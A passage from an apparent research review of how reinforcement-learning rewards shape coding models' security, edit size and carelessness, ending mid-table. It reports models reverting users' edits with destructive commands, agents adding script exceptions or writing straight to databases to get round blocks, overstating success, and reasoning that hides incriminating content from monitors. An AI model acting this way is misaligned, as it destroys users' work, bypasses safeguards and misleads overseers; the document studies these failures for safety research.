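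An example from Yao and colleagues' training fits this account. Under the combined reward, the 0.5B model first learned to send the user's text separately from the query, which still used AND where the task required OR. Later it corrected the logic and added a conversion to a number.

The published totals also allow a rough comparison of pass rates for unsafe and safe SQL programs. Before training, unsafe programs passed more often than safe ones in the 0.5B model (46% against 37%), about equally often in the 3B model (61% against 59%) and less often in the 7B model (50% against 67%, with only 10 unsafe programs). After test-only training, unsafe programs passed more often in all three. Across the three models, 203 of 239 unsafe programs passed (85%), compared with 10 of 16 safe ones.

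The advantage may therefore have emerged during training. At first, many programs fail because the query's logic is wrong, which affects safe and unsafe versions alike. Once the model gets the logic right, a mistake that affects only the safe version matters more. As the model writes more unsafe queries, it gets more practice at making them work. The totals aren't enough to confirm this, because they combine different tasks, while training favours attempts that do better than expected for their task.

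If this account is right, the amount of damage depends on small technical details of the tasks. If the unsafe query had tended to crash, training would have pushed the models towards safe queries. The SQL result shows that test-only reward can cause severe damage, but not how often it does.

### Whether the code checker can be trusted

Yao and colleagues used the same checker to train the combined-reward models and to grade them. A model can learn to avoid whatever the checker flags without becoming safer in general, so the near-perfect scores for the combined reward are probably too high. The checker played no part in training the test-only models, so this problem doesn't affect their measured drop in SQL safety.

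Another of their experiments suggests how large this advantage is. They replaced the checker in the combined reward with security tests, then graded the models with the checker as before. The 7B model's SQL programs were clean 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on the checker and 6% for the one trained on ordinary tests alone. Rewarding safety with security tests therefore also prevented the collapse. But on the broader tasks, the programs from the model trained with security tests were clean only 47% of the time, compared with 83% for the model trained on the checker. Either the model learned less from the security tests, or much of the 83% reflects skill at satisfying one particular checker.

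The checker may also flag safe code. Yao and colleagues designed it to catch as many flaws as possible, accepting some false alarms. When they trained the 7B model to imitate known safe solutions to the broader tasks, 87% of its programs worked but the checker cleared only 51%. Some of the failures were probably false alarms, though imperfect imitation may explain others, so the absolute levels on the broader tasks are unreliable. The fall on the SQL tasks is too large to attribute to false alarms, because the same checker had cleared 88% of the untrained model's SQL programs.

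*Beyond Passing Tests* found a similar pattern across many methods. Compared with sampling several answers and keeping the best one, methods that involved extra training were clearly better only at reducing the number of issues flagged by their own code checkers. Security methods reduced the number of detected flaws far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure.

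### Training on correctness and the size of edits

The same comparison with the untrained model is possible for over-editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder to repair short programs in Python and Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone, and another with a reward that also took edit size into account. The models generated the training data themselves by inserting bugs into correct programs.

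The strictest measure is the share of repairs that pass their tests and change no more lines than the reference fix. Dividing it by the overall pass rate gives the share of passing repairs that meet this size limit.

| Task and model | Tests passed: untrained | Correctness only | Combined | Small repairs among those that pass: untrained | Correctness only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
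| Python, 3B | 54% | 81% | 79% | 63% | 43% | 86% |
| Python, 7B | 86% | 90% | 91% | 70% | 53% | 90% |
| Verilog, 3B | 46% | 48% | 53% | 74% | 39% | 71% |
| Verilog, 7B | 57% | 68% | 69% | 64% | 12% | 99% |

Training on correctness alone made passing repairs less precise in all four cases. Ke and colleagues' measure does not show this for the 3B model on Python because it counts small, correct repairs as a share of all attempts, which stayed at about 34%. The pass rate rose by half, so small repairs became a much smaller share of the successes. Some of the change might be due to the models solving new, harder tasks, but that does not explain the result for the 3B model on Verilog, where the pass rate rose by only two points while the share of small repairs nearly halved.

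Many of the oversized repairs were also far over the limit. After correctness-only training, about 65% of the 7B model's passing Verilog repairs changed more than twice as many lines as the reference fix, up from about 15% before training.

In one Python example, a function should take a number as text and round it to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, but the buggy version rounds halves the wrong way. The model trained with the combined reward swapped two function calls. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function and dropped the old code's careful handling of the text. Its version still rounds negative halves the wrong way, so it would fail a good set of tests.

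Correctness-only training led to large rewrites even though they weren't needed for a high pass rate. The combined-reward models passed about as many tests or more with much smaller edits. Rewriting may be easier for a small model, because it can write a familiar function from scratch without finding the bug. Correctness-only training on Python also affected repairs in Verilog, which the training didn't include. The share of small repairs among a model's passing Verilog repairs fell from about 64% to 22%, and its Verilog pass rate dropped by eight percentage points.

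Zhu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With a reward for correctness alone, the model repaired 73.5% of programs, and its passing repairs exceeded the smallest fix by an average of 0.189. With the combined reward, it repaired 78.2%, and the average excess was 0.050. The combined reward produced smaller edits, but the comparison doesn't show that training on correctness alone made edits larger, because it includes no score for the untrained model on the same test.

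The nearest published figure is the untrained model's excess of 0.089 on a different test, which had exactly one bug per program. The two tests differ too much for a comparison with 0.189 to show that training doubled the excess.

Better evidence about the untrained model's excess comes from a version of the combined-reward training that used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The model with the smallest add-on, which could change its behavior very little, had an excess of 0.166 on the main test. The combined reward lowers the excess, so the untrained model probably started at 0.166 or higher. If so, training on correctness alone raised the excess by about 0.02 at most, and may not have raised it at all.

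The two experiments may therefore differ on whether a correctness-only reward makes edits larger. They used different models, and training length could also matter, since Ke and colleagues saw edits grow during training. Ke and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence on cause because it includes the models before training.

### A cure for damage the reward did not cause

Another experiment closely matches the second row of the invented table, in which a new reward removes an old flaw. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to judge whether code is vulnerable, then used its verdicts to reward another, a method they call SecCoderX. They graded the results with two outside benchmarks, so the model could not succeed merely by earning high rewards from the judge model.

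| Version of the 7B model | Safe programs | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Trained without the security reward | 48.1% | 59.7% |
| Trained with the full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% |

Adding the security reward raised the share of safe programs by about six percentage points. Without it, the trained model was as safe as the untrained one, so leaving security out of the reward did no visible harm.

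This reward contained no tests, because building a good test suite for each of 24,000 training prompts would have cost too much. Wu and colleagues instead rewarded the model for staying close to the code it had written before training. Removing the security reward left mainly an incentive to keep the code at a similar length, so the experiment serves roughly as a control. It suggests that RL on security-sensitive tasks need not by itself make a model less safe, which makes it more likely that the reward caused the SQL collapse. It gives no evidence on whether rewarding passed tests is harmless.

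*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives only weak evidence that ordinary PPO training makes code less secure. The share of C and C++ programs from a 7B model that were both working and secure fell from 28.9% before training to 26.9% after. The paper concludes that without an explicit safety objective, PPO tends to optimize the overall reward, and the model gets worse at complex security cases. But the published percentages fit a test of 52 programs, in which case the fall is a single program. The trained model also improved on two other security benchmarks, from 75.9% to 84.5% and from 61.9% to 65.8%. Its reward came from a model that scores code, so this was not test-only training.

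### How added rewards fail

In Yao and colleagues' early experiments, rewarding only clean code led to empty programs. Their later results suggest that smaller models are more prone to this kind of failure. On the maintainability tasks, quality-only training gave the 0.5B model a clean-code score of 99.8%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 20% to 4%. For the 7B model, that share fell only from 59% to 56%.

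The quality-only reward ignored whether code worked, yet the larger (7B) model's pass rate stayed within about five points of its starting level on all three sets of tasks. The model could satisfy the checker while writing real programs, and it mostly did. This is evidence that a goal the reward omits can survive training if neglecting it doesn't increase the reward.

SecCoderX guards against empty code by comparing each program's length with that of the model's original answer. The length score, l, is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, and −2 if the change is extreme. If s is 2 for code judged safe and 0 otherwise, and a is the similarity in structure to the original answer (from 0 to 1), the reward is

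s + l + s × l × (1 + a)

plus a point for correct formatting. Safe code of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 earns 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 6.6. Unsafe code of normal length earns 1. An empty program counts as safe but earns 2 − 2 − 4 = −4. The guard works, but it also discourages a good fix that needs a very different structure. When the researchers removed the similarity term, safety rose by two points and the functional score fell by more than five.

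Edit-size penalties also need care. In Zhu and colleagues' combined reward, a failed repair earns −0.2 and a passing one earns 0.1 minus its excess, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 earns less than a failed one. This did no harm in their experiment because they had inserted the bugs and knew that a small fix existed. For a real bug that requires a redesign, the same rule would favor giving up over a large working repair.

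Ke and colleagues avoid this by keeping the penalty small and applying it only to correct repairs. A correct repair earns

1 − β × σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its edit size exceeds the average for correct repairs in the group, and σ squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty applies only when most attempts in a group succeed. In their best setting β is 0.05, so the penalty can never exceed 5% of the reward.

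Such a small penalty can still have a large effect because of how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose all eight attempts pass, four with small edits and four with large ones. Under a test-only reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With the penalty, the small edits have z = −1 and get a reward of about 0.987, while the large ones have z = +1 and get about 0.963. The standard deviation of these rewards is only about 0.012, and dividing by it produces advantages of +1 and −1, which are of ordinary size. This may help explain how the combined reward made edits so much smaller without lowering the pass rate. A larger penalty (β = 0.25) did lower the 7B model's Python pass rate, from 91.2% to 88.8%.

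Sometimes a new reward doesn't improve the thing it measures. Zhu and colleagues tried rewarding small edits and low cognitive complexity together. The resulting repairs added slightly more complexity than those from training on correctness alone (0.769 against 0.677), and far more than those from the reward without the complexity term (0.185). They suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for small repairs. Many repairs don't change it, so it often gives the model nothing to learn from.

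### From short programs to coding agents

The test-only and correctness-only models in these experiments have at most 7 billion parameters and write or repair short programs. The results could differ for an agent working in a repository. Ke and colleagues' models returned the whole program each time, so a rewrite was as easy to submit as a small fix. An agent usually edits parts of existing files, where a sweeping rewrite takes more work and is more likely to break a regression test. A repository may also contain a safe database function for the agent to copy. On the other hand, an agent takes many more steps to earn a single reward, which gives it more chances to develop habits that the tests never check.

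The direction of the effect in agents is therefore uncertain, even though the mechanism is real in small models. The cheapest test would compare an agent's model just before and just after RL, using the same agent program. A developer who trained with a test-only reward, as Kimi-Dev's developers did, could run both versions on SusVibes and compare the share of working solutions that contain a security hole. A fuller experiment would train a third copy with a combined reward and grade it with attacks not used in training.

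Researchers would need about 290 working solutions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the insecure share from 70% to 80%. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced about 106 in one run of SusVibes. At that rate, each version would need to attempt every task about three times, and more if repeated attempts tend to contain the same vulnerability. Researchers should also repeat the training at least a few times, since a single run could make the model's code less secure by chance.

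## How far frontier coding models are trained on tests alone

The collapse of SQL safety in models of up to 7 billion parameters matters for commercial coding agents only if their developers use similar rewards. Researchers working on open models often publish the full reward, while companies that sell coding agents tend to name the parts of their rewards without giving the weights. The companies' disclosures from 2025 and 2026 still show that several of them reward more than passing tests.

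### Rewards that depend only on tests

Test-only reward is common in published research, and Kimi-Dev is one example. Huang, Yang and colleagues write in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that training for software engineering agents "typically relies on" final results a computer can check, such as whether all unit tests pass. In the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Kuaishou describes a similar approach for the coding part of a more general model. The reward for self-contained programming problems depends on the share of hidden tests passed and on failures such as running out of time or memory.

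Researchers have also used such rewards on very large models. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. They used 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks. The reward was the fraction of the task's target checks that passed, so an empty patch earned nothing, and it dropped to zero if any regression test failed.

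After this training, the model solved 43.4% of DeepSWE tasks on a single attempt, up from 31.0%, and 64.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, up from 60.1%. Its median attempt on DeepSWE and on one of the terminal benchmarks took 24–35% fewer steps. The model may have wasted less effort or checked less of the surrounding code. The benchmark scores don't show which, because they also come from tests and other automatic checks.

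This model would suit a before-and-after comparison on SusVibes because Mehta and colleagues trained only a LoRA add-on, which anyone with a copy could switch on and off. The comparison would measure only the effect of that extra training. The starting model had already learned to work as a coding agent, and any bad habits it picked up then would appear in both runs.

### Rewards that also cover quality

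OpenAI has aimed for more than passing tests since its early Codex models. *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) lists three goals of RL for GPT-5-Codex: code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" (PR means pull request), close adherence to instructions, and running tests repeatedly until they pass. A reward based only on tests would not include the first two. The third encourages the model to select patches by whether they pass tests as it works, which can let harmful patches through even when the reward covers other things. OpenAI doesn't say how it scored style or how much style counted.

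Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's reward in more detail. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code and then applied RL. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how succinct it was and how well it followed software engineering principles. Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools, such as writing a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. It also evaluates its models on code quality and how they handle ambiguous requests, using tasks from its own engineers' work. These tasks involve a median of 181 changed lines, far more than in SWE-bench Verified.

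Another part of the reward makes effort costly. Cursor subtracts a penalty

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted total of the agent's reasoning, tool use and turns, and k and q control how fast the penalty flattens out. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, values chosen here only for illustration, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points and the next 96 cost 16. Each unit costs about four times as much at the start as it does later, so the penalty discourages extra checks most on short tasks like the "notes.txt" fix.

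This penalty gives an agent a reason to take less care, but it is separate from the test result. If Composer 2 fails to look for other callers of a function, the cause could be the penalty Cursor put on looking.

Cognition, the company behind the agent Devin, makes a similar claim in *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), where it says it taught the model to write maintainable code, "not just code that passes tests". It promises less verbose output and fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks, the kind of defensive code Karpathy complained about. TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second* adds that the training combined ordinary tests, rubrics (written grading criteria) and grading by agents. Cognition's announcement gives no figures for verbosity or try-catch blocks, so readers can't tell how well this worked. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a Cognition benchmark that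 could provide some evidence, with tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers and grades for style, test quality and whether a patch stays within its scope.

Cosine's final reward also combines verified correctness with a quality grade. Huang and colleagues, some of whom did the work at ByteDance, use a language model to score an agent's attempts against human-written criteria. Tests are therefore one part of the reward at several companies, but none of these accounts shows how large a part.

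### Training against destructive actions

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found that a user had edited the project during the task. An agent might run "git reset --hard", for example, which restores the last committed version of the project and erases the user's uncommitted changes, and the task's tests could still all pass.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a reward aimed at this problem. During RL, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the model received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for a later model. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program for the agent to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

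OpenAI then measured how well each model avoided destructive actions and preserved the user's changes. The scores for the last two models below come from OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces OpenAI's results, so they are less certain.

| Model | Avoidance score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

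The scores improved, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new reward. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored only five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex, and the two models differ in other ways. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI also changed the instructions. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the simulated user and one without.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the models reverted users' edits. If an agent works alone in most of its training tasks, any unexpected change is probably its own mistake, and undoing it is a sensible habit. The habit becomes harmful only when somebody else is editing the files. If this explanation is right, the training tasks are as much a cause as the reward, because penalising lost work would have no effect unless some tasks included a user's work.

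### What OpenAI measures about scope and carelessness

OpenAI's more recent training covers a wider range of behaviour. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, and teaches the model to be careful with actions that have serious consequences. OpenAI doesn't say how large these penalties are compared with the reward for working code.

To estimate how Astra would behave in practice, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. A language model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

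The last three rows of the table come from separate tests in simulated workplaces, which OpenAI designed to provoke failures and ran without its usual safeguards.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks flagged at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Coding tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
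| Took a destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |

One of Astra's level-3 cases resembles the deleted file-name check. A user asked the agent to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script accepted only the main branch, so Astra added an exception to the script and tried to deploy. In another case, the application blocked Astra from adding fake users to a test workspace, so Astra tried to write them directly into the database. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

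The fall from 73 flags to 34 is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from misalignment being harder to detect in Astra. OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed signs more often that it suspected a test (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%). That suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, since the fall is slightly larger (57%) when those tasks are left out.

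These rates are also weak evidence about the quality of the patches. The monitor looks for overreach, carelessness and deception, and an agent that deletes a file-name check because it believes the check is pointless may show none of these. OpenAI's examples of low-severity misbehaviour are overstated confidence and exaggerated success, which concern what the agent tells the user rather than the quality of its code. A rate of 0.063% is therefore compatible with the high share of insecure solutions on SusVibes, where the tasks are also much more dangerous than average.

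### Side effects under other rewards

Developers have seen unwanted habits develop during RL even when they rewarded more than passing tests. Cursor found that Composer 2 began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, which are unneeded edits that a maintainer would have to remove. The length penalty may have contributed if it penalized reasoning more than comments, but Cursor doesn't say whether it did. Cursor responds to such habits by adding more rewards.

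Cognition's next model, SWE-1.6, allows a rough comparison because it started from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that they refined their RL method and made about a hundred times more compute available for it. The preview scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. They attribute some new faults to large-scale RL, including overthinking, checking its own work excessively and taking many turns. The model also stopped writing unnecessary unit tests and documentation, and it explored the codebase more before writing code.

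More RL produced an agent that checks too much, which is the opposite of what the effort argument implies. But Baronio and colleagues give impressions without measurements and don't describe the reward, so we can't tell from the comparison what caused either change.

In its launch post for Kimi K3, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation (Kimi, 2026). When the user's intention is unclear, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. That explanation is plausible, because an agent that stops to ask a question makes no progress if nobody is there to answer. It would hold whether Moonshot graded those tasks with tests or in some other way.

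### When tests outweigh the rest of a reward

If a model causes damage after training with a mixed reward, tests are to blame only if they outweigh the other parts for that kind of damage. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, and a harmful habit raises the chance of passing by a. A second grader notices the harm with probability d and deducts c points when it does. On average, the habit increases the total reward if

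a > d × c

In the earlier example, unsafe attempts passed 75% of the time and safe ones 50%, so a is 0.25. If the deduction is half a point, the second grader must flag more than half of the unsafe patches before training favours safety. A grader that mainly checks style could easily miss more than half of them. Training on tests may therefore still lead a model to cause security damage, even if its developer gives quality a large weight.

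The fallback that returns empty text when a file is missing raised the pass rate by only one percentage point in the other example. With the same deduction, these fallbacks lower the average reward if the grader detects more than 2% of them. If defensive clutter persists in models such as SWE-1.5, whose developer says it trained the model to avoid this, a small advantage in passing tests is a poor explanation. The second grader could be the cause if its criteria reward code that handles every possible error.

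The influence of the tests also depends on how often some attempts at a task pass and others fail. If all eight attempts pass, the test result doesn't distinguish between them, so the other parts of the reward determine what the model learns. With independent attempts, this happens in about 43% of groups when the pass rate is 90%, but in under 2% when it is 60%. Stronger models will therefore learn more from the other parts, unless developers keep giving them harder tasks, as Cursor does late in training.

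The training algorithm can change this balance even if the reward weights stay the same. Cursor does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because that would magnify small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts. In the earlier example of eight passing repairs, Ke and colleagues' edit penalty produced advantages of +1 and −1, but without the division they would be about +0.012 and −0.012. In a group where half the attempts pass, the tests alone would give +0.5 and −0.5 without the division, about forty times as much. Under Cursor's method, a quality reward therefore has to be large to affect training as much as the tests do.

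Developers already have the data to find out which part of the reward dominates. They could search a training run's logs for a fault, such as a deleted check, and compare the total reward for attempts with that fault to the total for other attempts at the same task. If the faulty attempts earned more, developers could use the separate scores for each part of the reward to see whether the extra came from the tests.

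## Whether the damage shrinks with capability or with instructions

Comparing stronger models with weaker ones, and one model under different instructions, can help show whether an agent deletes the "notes.txt" check because it doesn't understand the danger or because it understands but has no habit of acting on it. In the first case, the deletions should become less frequent as models improve. In the second, they might continue however capable the agent becomes, but stop when a user asks for secure code.

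How much we can learn from giving an agent an instruction depends on how specific the instruction is. "Write secure code" doesn't identify the danger, so if the agent then keeps the check, it already had the ability. Its earlier failure could have come from a habit shaped by the reward or from a requirement that nobody had stated. If the agent still deletes the check, the request may have been too vague. Following "reject names that contain slashes" is little evidence of ability, because the user has already identified the danger, but failing to follow it is strong evidence of weakness.

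### Solve rate and unneeded code

Goel and colleagues looked for unneeded code by undoing patches one block at a time. Across 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, the Spearman correlation between a model's solve rate and the share of its code that the tests needed was −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). GPT-5.6 Luna left the least unneeded code, although 14 of the other models solved more tasks.

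On the longer DeepSWE tasks, the correlation was −0.59 across 17 models, so better solvers tended to leave more unneeded code. Better solvers also complete harder tasks, where patches may contain more unneeded code, but the correlation was still −0.52 when the researchers compared models only on the same tasks. Unneeded code also increases with solving ability within some model families.

| Models, oldest to newest | DeepSWE tasks solved | Unneeded share of code blocks | Difference from other models on the same tasks, in points |
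|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5 | 50%, 65%, 67% | 13%, 19%, 21% | −4.5, −2.7, +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 42%, 68%, 66% | 20%, 27%, 25% | −0.1, +4.7, +4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 58%, 60%, 68% | 21%, 23%, 23% | +1.8, +2.0, +2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | 21%, 47% | 20%, 20% | −2.3, −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5 | 42%, 57% | 19%, 18% | −1.7, −4.2 |

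This is weak evidence that skill makes models over-edit. Models from one company share data and training methods, so the 17 models aren't independent. A strong model may also write a fuller version of a feature, including cases that the task tests don't check. By the same measure, about 21% of the code in developers' DeepSWE patches was unneeded. Still, if weakness were the main cause of unneeded code, the share should have fallen clearly from the weakest models to the strongest, and it didn't on either benchmark.

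### Size, reasoning and model generation

On the short functions that Zhu and colleagues damaged on purpose, newer models often make smaller edits. The study's excess score, which measures how far a passing repair exceeds the smallest fix, averaged 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.070 for Claude Opus 4.7, both without reasoning. Opus is a larger model than Sonnet, but scores also fell within the Sonnet line, to 0.151 for version 4 and 0.101 for version 4.6. With reasoning on, the scores of OpenAI's models fell from 0.438 (GPT-5) to 0.395 (GPT-5.4) and 0.299 (GPT-5.5). DeepSeek's scores rose from 0.201 for V3 to 0.235 for V3.1 and 0.275 for V3.2.

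Among the 26 models that Zhu and colleagues ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, the Spearman correlation between pass rate and excess is about −0.86. Models that passed more often on these functions tended to make smaller edits, as the weakness view predicts. But large edits could also cause the failures, because a model that rewrites a whole function has more chances to break it. The 26 models also cover a wider range of ability than the 18 that Goel and colleagues tested, and include several from 2024 and 2025.

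Larger models don't necessarily over-edit less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, pass rates generally rose with size, but the excess also rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion. In a second run with slightly different prompts, it rose from 0.135 to 0.155. The averages for the smallest models are not very informative because they cover only the few functions those models repaired.

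Reasoning has mixed effects on over-editing. Zhu and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on repairs that both versions got right. Reasoning slightly reduced excess editing in most models but slightly increased it in Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's average excess was about 0.299 in both modes, but its repairs added more cognitive complexity with reasoning (1.02 points) than without it (0.79). If too little reasoning caused over-editing, turning reasoning on should have helped more consistently.

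### Security across model generations

Newer models write much more working code on security-sensitive tasks, but most of it is still insecure. Zhao and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in three agent programs on the early 200-task version of SusVibes. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Agent program | Working solutions, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Working and secure, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Working solutions that were insecure |
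|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 19.5%, 38.0% | 7.0%, 11.0% | 64%, 71% |
| OpenHands | 21.5%, 53.5% | 8.5%, 9.0% | 60%, 83% |
| Claude Code | 15.0%, 34.5% | 4.5%, 4.5% | 70%, 87% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved many tasks that its predecessor couldn't, and those may have been the more dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by including only tasks that all three models tested had solved in OpenHands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest coder of the three, wrote secure code for 27.6% of these tasks, compared with 20.7% for Kimi K2 and 17.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only 29 tasks, so the largest gap would be three tasks.

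Later models look much the same. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds part of a project. The instructions describe only what the code should do, and the security tests attack the running program. The agents passed the functional tests on 73.6–91.3% of tasks, but their code was both working and secure on only 16.4–25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result.

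DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 73.6% of the tasks working, and 76% of those working solutions were insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol got 89.1% working, but 72% of its working solutions were still insecure. On SusVibes, too, the insecure share of working solutions is only modestly lower for newer models. If limited coding ability were the main cause, a much better coder should have avoided many more of the vulnerabilities on the same tasks.

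Taking more steps during a task didn't make the code much more secure either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task of the models that Wu and colleagues ran in Claude Code and still wrote the most secure code. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as insecure ones. This is evidence against the idea that agents leave security holes mainly to save effort, at least if the number of steps is a fair measure of effort.

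A large gap in ability does seem to matter. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes in the same agent program. On tasks where both produced working code, Qwen's code was less secure, and Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden danger or test for it. The tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol planned and Qwen didn't tended to be the ones where only GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure (a correlation of 0.50). For testing, the correlation was only 0.19. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.65 for writing the relevant protection into the code, but that link is nearly true by definition, since the security tests check for that protection.

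### Asking for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their request and reran everything. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 across 50 settings, which include many models both with and without reasoning, and it fell in every setting. The repairs also added 27% less complexity, and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1).

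The extra words reduced over-editing most in the models that over-edited most. The excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, but only from 0.070 to 0.056 for Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning. GPT-5.5 with the extra words still over-edited more than Opus 4.7 without them, so the wording of the request explains only part of the difference between models.

The added words don't indicate where the bug is, so the models must already have been able to make smaller repairs. The higher pass rate on these tasks is more surprising, because the insurance argument implies that leaving out extra checks and fallbacks should lower it. Earlier training might still have taught the models to add such code, through other tasks where it did help pass tests.

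About two-thirds of the excess remained, but more forceful wording can remove more of it. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B:

| Request | Tests passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
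| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit reveals part of the answer, since none of the smallest fixes touched more than two lines. Asking for the smallest possible patch, which gives no such hint, removed more than 70% of the excess without lowering the pass rate. For this model, at least, over-editing depends mostly on how it interprets what the user wants.

Instructions may work less well in real projects. According to Goel and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that requests for minimal patches "barely help" there. Luo and colleagues measured patch size, and many of the extra lines in agents' patches are tests, which a model may not treat as part of the fix. It is also rarely clear from a real bug how small the fix could be.

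### Security reminders and hints

In SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of hint on SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In one, they gave the agent a list of all the types of security weakness in the benchmark and had it pick out the relevant ones before coding. In the other, they told it which type the task involved. In the published version, the hints lowered the share of working solutions by up to 7 percentage points. According to their conference slides, the share of secure solutions rose by only about 3 points. On 186 tasks, that gain is about six solutions, which could be due to chance.

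The early version gives fuller results, for 200 tasks.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 56.0% | 10.5% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to agents concentrating on security and overlooking ordinary edge cases. They point out that many tasks with working solutions under the general reminder failed under the hints, while some insecure solutions became secure. Some of these results would change even without a hint, because an agent that repeats a task doesn't always get the same result. But random variation should cancel out across all the tasks, and the number of working solutions fell under both hints.

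The hint named the type of flaw, so its failure is good evidence of weakness in the agent. When the agent picked its own list, it chose an average of 7.5 types per task. Where its solution worked but was insecure, the list had included the right type about 61% of the time. With so many guesses, this doesn't show that the agent had recognised the danger, but listing the right type clearly wasn't enough. An agent can also know that a function is at risk of path traversal without knowing which line lets the attacker through.

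Wu and colleagues got a much larger effect from a vaguer instruction. They added one sentence to all 450 tasks, asking for code that works, is secure, and has no plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working, without and with the reminder | Working and secure | Working solutions that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
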